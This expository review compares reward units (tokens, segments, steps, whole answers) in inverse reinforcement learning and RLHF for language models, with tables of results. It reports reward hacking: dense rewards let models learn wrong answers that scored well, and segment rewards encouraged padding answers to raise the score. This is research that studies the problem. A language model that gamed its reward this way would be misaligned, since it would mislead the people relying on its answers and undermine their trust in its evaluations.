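A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. Suppose a model is asked how many mugs remain after someone who owns 12 breaks a third of them, and it writes "A third of 12 is 4. 12 − 4 is 8. So 8 mugs remain." A designer can treat this answer as one action chosen from all possible answers, as three reasoning steps, or as about 25 tokens. A reward for the whole answer is a single number, while rewards for steps can score the division and the subtraction separately. To reward individual tokens, the designer has to assign values to words such as "A" and "is", whose contribution depends on what comes next.

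Designers choose a unit of text, such as a token, a segment or a whole answer, once for the reward model and again for the training algorithm. The reward model, a network that scores text, learns from demonstrations or preferences in one unit. The training algorithm uses the scores to improve the language model, which is the policy here, and assigns credit in its own unit. It can spread one score for a whole answer over hundreds of tokens, or average hundreds of token scores into one. Many papers change only how the algorithm assigns credit, so their results concern how well a language model learns from a given reward, not which reward a learner should infer.

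### Expert reasoning scored at three levels

The most direct test of the reward unit comes from Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. An earlier version appeared at the ICLR 2026 conference as *Learning Reasoning Reward Models from Expert Demonstration via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, R-AIRL, infers a reward from worked solutions to problems. The score of a solution y with T tokens is

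$$R(y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t\, r(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where x is the question, y_t is a token and y_{<t} is the text before it. The mask m_t is 1 where the reward model has to give a score and 0 elsewhere. The sparse version scores only the last token, the interval version every 15th token, and the dense version all of them. In the dense version, dividing by T also stops a long solution from counting as more evidence than a short one.

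The objective is adversarial, as in AIRL:

$$\max_{r}\ \min_{\pi}\ E_{\text{expert}}[R(y)] - E_{\pi}[R(y)]$$

Training alternates between two steps. The first adjusts the reward r to widen the gap between the experts' average score and the language model's. The second adjusts the language model π to write solutions that score higher, which narrows the gap.

The reward comes from a classifier, or critic, that estimates the probability D that the text so far belongs to a good solution. The reward for a token is log D − log(1 − D), so a probability of 0.9 gives +2.2 and a probability of 0.1 gives −2.2. A critic trained only to separate experts' solutions from the model's could rely on writing style, so Fanconi and colleagues also count a model's solution as good if its final answer matches the expert's. The bad examples are solutions with a different final answer and copies of expert solutions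 with errors inserted.

In a test with a smaller model on school mathematics, matching final answers raised accuracy from 31% to 56%. The sparse reward is close to an estimate of whether the final answer is right, so it contains less than one might expect from a reward inferred from expert reasoning.

The labels also apply to whole solutions, so if a solution goes wrong in its last step, dense training labels its correct early tokens as bad too. The critic can still learn where errors are, because an expert solution and its corrupted copy are identical up to the inserted error. Tokens before the error therefore get both good and bad labels, while the corrupted tokens after it get only bad ones.

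To train the language model on the reward, the algorithm copies each sparse or interval score back over the tokens before it, averages the scores over the solution, and compares that average with the averages of other solutions to the same question. Every token in a solution then receives the same credit. The three versions therefore assign rewards to different units, but all of them optimise the model at the level of the whole solution.

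The table gives the percentage of new questions that each model answered correctly. "Copying" means ordinary supervised training on the same expert solutions.

| Questions | Model | Copying | Sparse | Interval | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 78.8 | 38.4 |
| | Llama3.1-8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 67.6 | 64.6 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 87.8 | 89.6 |
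| Many subjects (MMLU-Pro) | Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 50.6 | 43.8 |
| | Llama3.1-8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 36.6 | 37.9 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 53.5 | 55.1 |
| Medicine (MedReason) | Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 66.3 | 67.6 |
| | Llama3.1-8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 76.3 | 76.7 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 69.1 | 69.3 |

The sparse reward was the best of the three in six of the nine rows, but the first row alone accounts for 63% of the total gap between sparse and dense rewards. On the medical questions, the three rewards are within 1.3 points of one another for each model, which is less than the margin of error. At least one of the three beat copying in seven rows. A reward based on checking the final answers directly did better than all three in every row.

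### Why dense rewards trained badly

Fanconi and colleagues followed the training of Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU-Pro and found that the learned reward could rise without a lasting gain in accuracy. This happened more often with denser rewards. They suggest that scoring every token amplifies the critic's mistakes, so the language model learns from a noisier signal.

Their accuracy figures probably understate the problem. For each method, they kept the model version that answered the most validation questions correctly, which someone without the correct answers couldn't do. The margins of error also cover only the choice of test questions, not the variation between training runs, which could be large for an unstable method.

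In a second experiment, the researchers used each reward to pick the best of 16 answers per question from the model trained by copying. For Qwen2.5-7B on school mathematics, this raised accuracy by 11.3 points with the sparse reward and 11.1 with the dense one. The dense reward was therefore about as good at ranking a fixed set of answers, although training with it led to an accuracy of 38.4%, compared with 85.8% for the sparse reward. The failure probably arose during training, as the model learned to produce wrong answers that scored well. On MMLU-Pro, however, the dense reward was also worse at ranking, with a gain of 0.5 points compared with 7.0.

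Averaging could contribute to both problems. Suppose the first 100 tokens of a solution are correct and score +2 each, while the last 50 are wrong and score −2 each. The solution averages +0.67, so it beats a correct one that scores +0.5 on every token. With a sparse reward, the scores compared would be −2 and +0.5, so the correct solution would win.

### Finding the wrong step

Dense rewards are more useful for finding where a solution goes wrong. Fanconi and colleagues took correct solutions to school mathematics problems, changed one number or operator in each, and looked for the largest drop in reward from one token to the next. The table gives the percentage of cases in which this drop was within seven tokens of the error, and the percentage expected by chance.

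| Reward model | Dense | Chance | Interval | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.9 | 31.3 | 65.5 | 52.3 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 80.6 | 33.1 | 86.1 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.3 | 31.8 | 78.9 | 52.9 |

The interval reward has the highest figures, including the 86.1% in the paper's abstract, but it works in blocks of 15 tokens, which are easy to guess correctly by chance. The dense reward beats chance by a wider margin with every model. It also placed the error within a single token 48% to 66% of the time, compared with 11% to 12% by chance. A sparse reward can't locate an error, because it gives only one score per solution.

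This test favoured the critics because they had been trained on expert solutions with the same kinds of changes to numbers and operators. It is less clear how often they would find mistakes that models make on their own, since the only evidence is individual examples.

The demonstrations can also limit the choice of unit. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) uses questions with expert answers as demonstrations, and the language model must develop its own reasoning. The critic learns to distinguish the expert's answer from the model's, so its unit is the answer. *rePIRL* also draws on inverse reinforcement learning, but it learns rewards for the reasoning process.

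### A reward for each phrase

Preferences between whole answers can also train a reward that scores short segments of text, as Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) do in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*. They assume that a word is easier to predict in the middle of a phrase than at the start of one, so they place segment boundaries where a language model is uncertain. At each token, they calculate the entropy of the model's prediction, which is high when many continuations are plausible. If the entropy exceeds 1.75, the token starts a new segment.

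An answer's score is the average of its segment rewards, and the Boltzmann model with β = 1 turns the scores of two answers into a preference.

Suppose answer A has two segments with a reward of 2 each, and answer B has an average reward of 1. The model predicts that people prefer A 73% of the time. Adding a harmless third segment with a reward of 0 to A would lower its average to 1.33 and the prediction to 58%. Every segment has equal weight whatever its length, so the entropy cutoff affects how much each phrase counts. Because people compare only whole answers, many sets of segment rewards fit any one comparison, just as many step rewards fit one choice of option.

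Yin and colleagues then trained one reward model on whole answers and another on segments, and used each to give the language model feedback at both levels. The first number in each cell is the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, and the second is the win rate on Arena-Hard. Both benchmarks use another language model as the judge. Before training on this feedback, the language model scored 18.9 and 25.1.

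| Reward learned for | Feedback on whole answers | Feedback on segments |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answers | 27.1 / 31.3 | 14.4 / 11.1 |
| Segments | 27.2 / 30.9 | 31.1 / 34.0 |

When feedback covered whole answers, the choice of reward model made almost no difference. Feedback on segments helped if the reward model had learned to score segments, and otherwise left the language model worse than before training. This is probably because the whole-answer reward model had only scored finished answers, so its scores for unfinished ones were unreliable. A reward learned at one level of detail therefore may not work at a finer one.

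Segments also did better than single tokens (27.8 and 27.2) and than pieces cut at punctuation marks (25.6 and 32.8). Entropy cutoffs from 1.75 to 2.25 worked well and gave segments averaging 10 to 22 tokens. Lowering the cutoff to 1.5, which shortens the segments, weakened the results. With two other language models, segments again scored highest on both benchmarks, though token rewards also beat whole-answer rewards on AlpacaEval.

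The advantage of segments depended on adjusting their scores. The reward model learns from the average of the segment scores, but the language model is trained to maximise their sum, so adding segments with positive scores increases its reward. Yin and colleagues reduce this incentive by comparing each score with the typical score at the same relative position in an answer. Without any such adjustment, the AlpacaEval win rate fell from 31.1 to 19.6, well below the result for whole-answer rewards, and the answers became longer.

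### Changing only how the model assigns credit

In standard training on human preferences, a reward model scores the finished answer and the algorithm treats every token as a separate decision. *MA-RLHF* (Chai, Sun and colleagues, 2024), an earlier method, leaves the reward model unchanged but groups consecutive tokens into "macro actions", options that usually stop after a fixed number of tokens. The language model still writes one token at a time, but the algorithm estimates values and assigns credit for each group. With groups of five, a 200-token answer contains 40 decisions instead of 200, so fewer decisions separate an early phrase from the final score.

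When trained to summarise online posts, a model with two billion parameters reached the same reward after about 1,700 updates with the new method as it did after 3,700 with the standard one. Chai and colleagues describe learning as 1.7 to 2 times faster overall. People preferred the new method's summaries 74% of the time for this model and 69% of the time for one with seven billion parameters, though they judged only 50 examples.

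The best group size depended on the task and the judge. The reward model scored summaries highest when the whole answer was one group, and dialogue highest with groups of ten tokens. GPT-4 rated summaries best overall with groups of five. Since the reward model was the same for every group size, these differences reflect how easily the algorithm can learn to provide what people want from a summary, rather than what they want.

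These comparisons can also depend on how the language model is trained. Many researchers save memory by training only a small add-on to the model, called a LoRA adapter. Lafuente-Mercado (2026) argues in *ARCA* that this can undermine common ways of dividing credit between tokens, such as giving more to surprising ones. The adapter changes the model's predictions so little that the credit each token gets mostly reflects the original model. The credit can also become nearly uniform or concentrate on a few arbitrary tokens. When an experiment finds no benefit from finer credit, the adapter may therefore be the cause. The supporting evidence comes from only seven training runs.

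In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) dispute the assumption that finer credit is always better. People judge whole answers, and their judgements are noisy, so dividing one score among hundreds of tokens can amplify the noise. Their method keeps the reward model fixed and divides its score in two stages. It first replaces each sentence with alternatives and uses the changes in score to set that sentence's share. A small network then divides each share among the sentence's tokens, within limits.

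The evidence supports combining the sentence and token stages more clearly than it supports the argument about noise. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, S2T-RLHF beat a version with only the sentence stage by 54.5% to 35.4%, and a version with only the token stage by about 49% to 42%. The token stage alone therefore came closer to the full method, but with a reward model as the judge, the sentence stage alone came closer. It is unclear which level matters more.

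Chen and colleagues also measured how much the training objective jumped from step to step. Early in training, the average jump was 0.0113 for the standard method (a single score for the whole answer), 0.0062 with the token stage, 0.0013 with the sentence stage and 0.0010 with both. On average, the objective was steadier with the sentence stage than with the token stage, and steadier with either than with the standard method, but the reported spread of each figure is larger than any of the differences. Their stronger evidence against fine-grained credit is that token-level methods sometimes collapsed at high learning rates.

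The S2T-RLHF paper adds that sentences may be the wrong unit for proofs and computer code, where a step can depend closely on earlier ones, and that the method can't correct a reward model that prefers bad answers. The debate has therefore moved from whether to assign credit more finely to which units suit the task, but few experiments change only the unit.

### Stage labels for small agents

A language model can also learn from demonstrations without a reward. In *Learning to Act with Task Progress*, Gan (2026) trained a small model, with 1.7 billion parameters, on demonstrations from a much larger one. The small model learned to do household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator. A typical task is to find a cup, heat it and put it on a table.

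Gan compared two main versions of the small model. Both received the same task histories and learned to copy the same actions. One also learned to label the current stage of the task as "locate", "transform" or "deliver". A program assigned these labels using only feedback available before each action, so they contained no information about the future, and the other version could in principle have worked out the stage from the history.

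The table gives the average percentage of 134 unseen tasks completed, with the standard deviation over three training runs. In the last column, the model learned the same extra field, but with a label that never changed.

| Demonstrations | Actions only | Actions and stages | Actions and a constant label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 42.5 ± 2.0 | 48.0 ± 2.8 | 31.6 ± 4.4 |
| 200 | 48.0 ± 12.1 | 67.7 ± 2.4 | 51.5 ± 11.7 |
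| 404 | 72.4 ± 1.5 | 72.4 ± 4.5 | 72.6 ± 1.6 |
| 808 | 76.9 ± 3.0 | 76.9 ± 3.3 | 77.1 ± 6.8 |

With 200 demonstrations, stage labels raised success by 19.7 percentage points. A constant label raised it by only 3.5, so the benefit came from the content of the labels, not the extra field. With 404 or 808 demonstrations, the labels did not change average success. The size of the gain at 200 demonstrations is uncertain because the model that learned only actions varied widely between runs, and all three runs used the same demonstrations.

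The stage labels seem to help the model move on to the next step at the right time. In tasks that required heating, cleaning or cooling an object, the model trained with stage labels more often started that step once it had the right object, while the model trained only on actions was more likely to keep searching. With more demonstrations, the action-only model increasingly made the same choices as the model with labels, presumably because its training data included enough examples of these transitions.

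Both versions learned by imitation, and neither inferred a reward. The experiment shows that a coarse description can make up for a shortage of demonstrations when a model learns what to do. It does not test whether stage labels would help a learner infer what the demonstrator wanted, or whether they would improve a reward, as stages have in some robot experiments.
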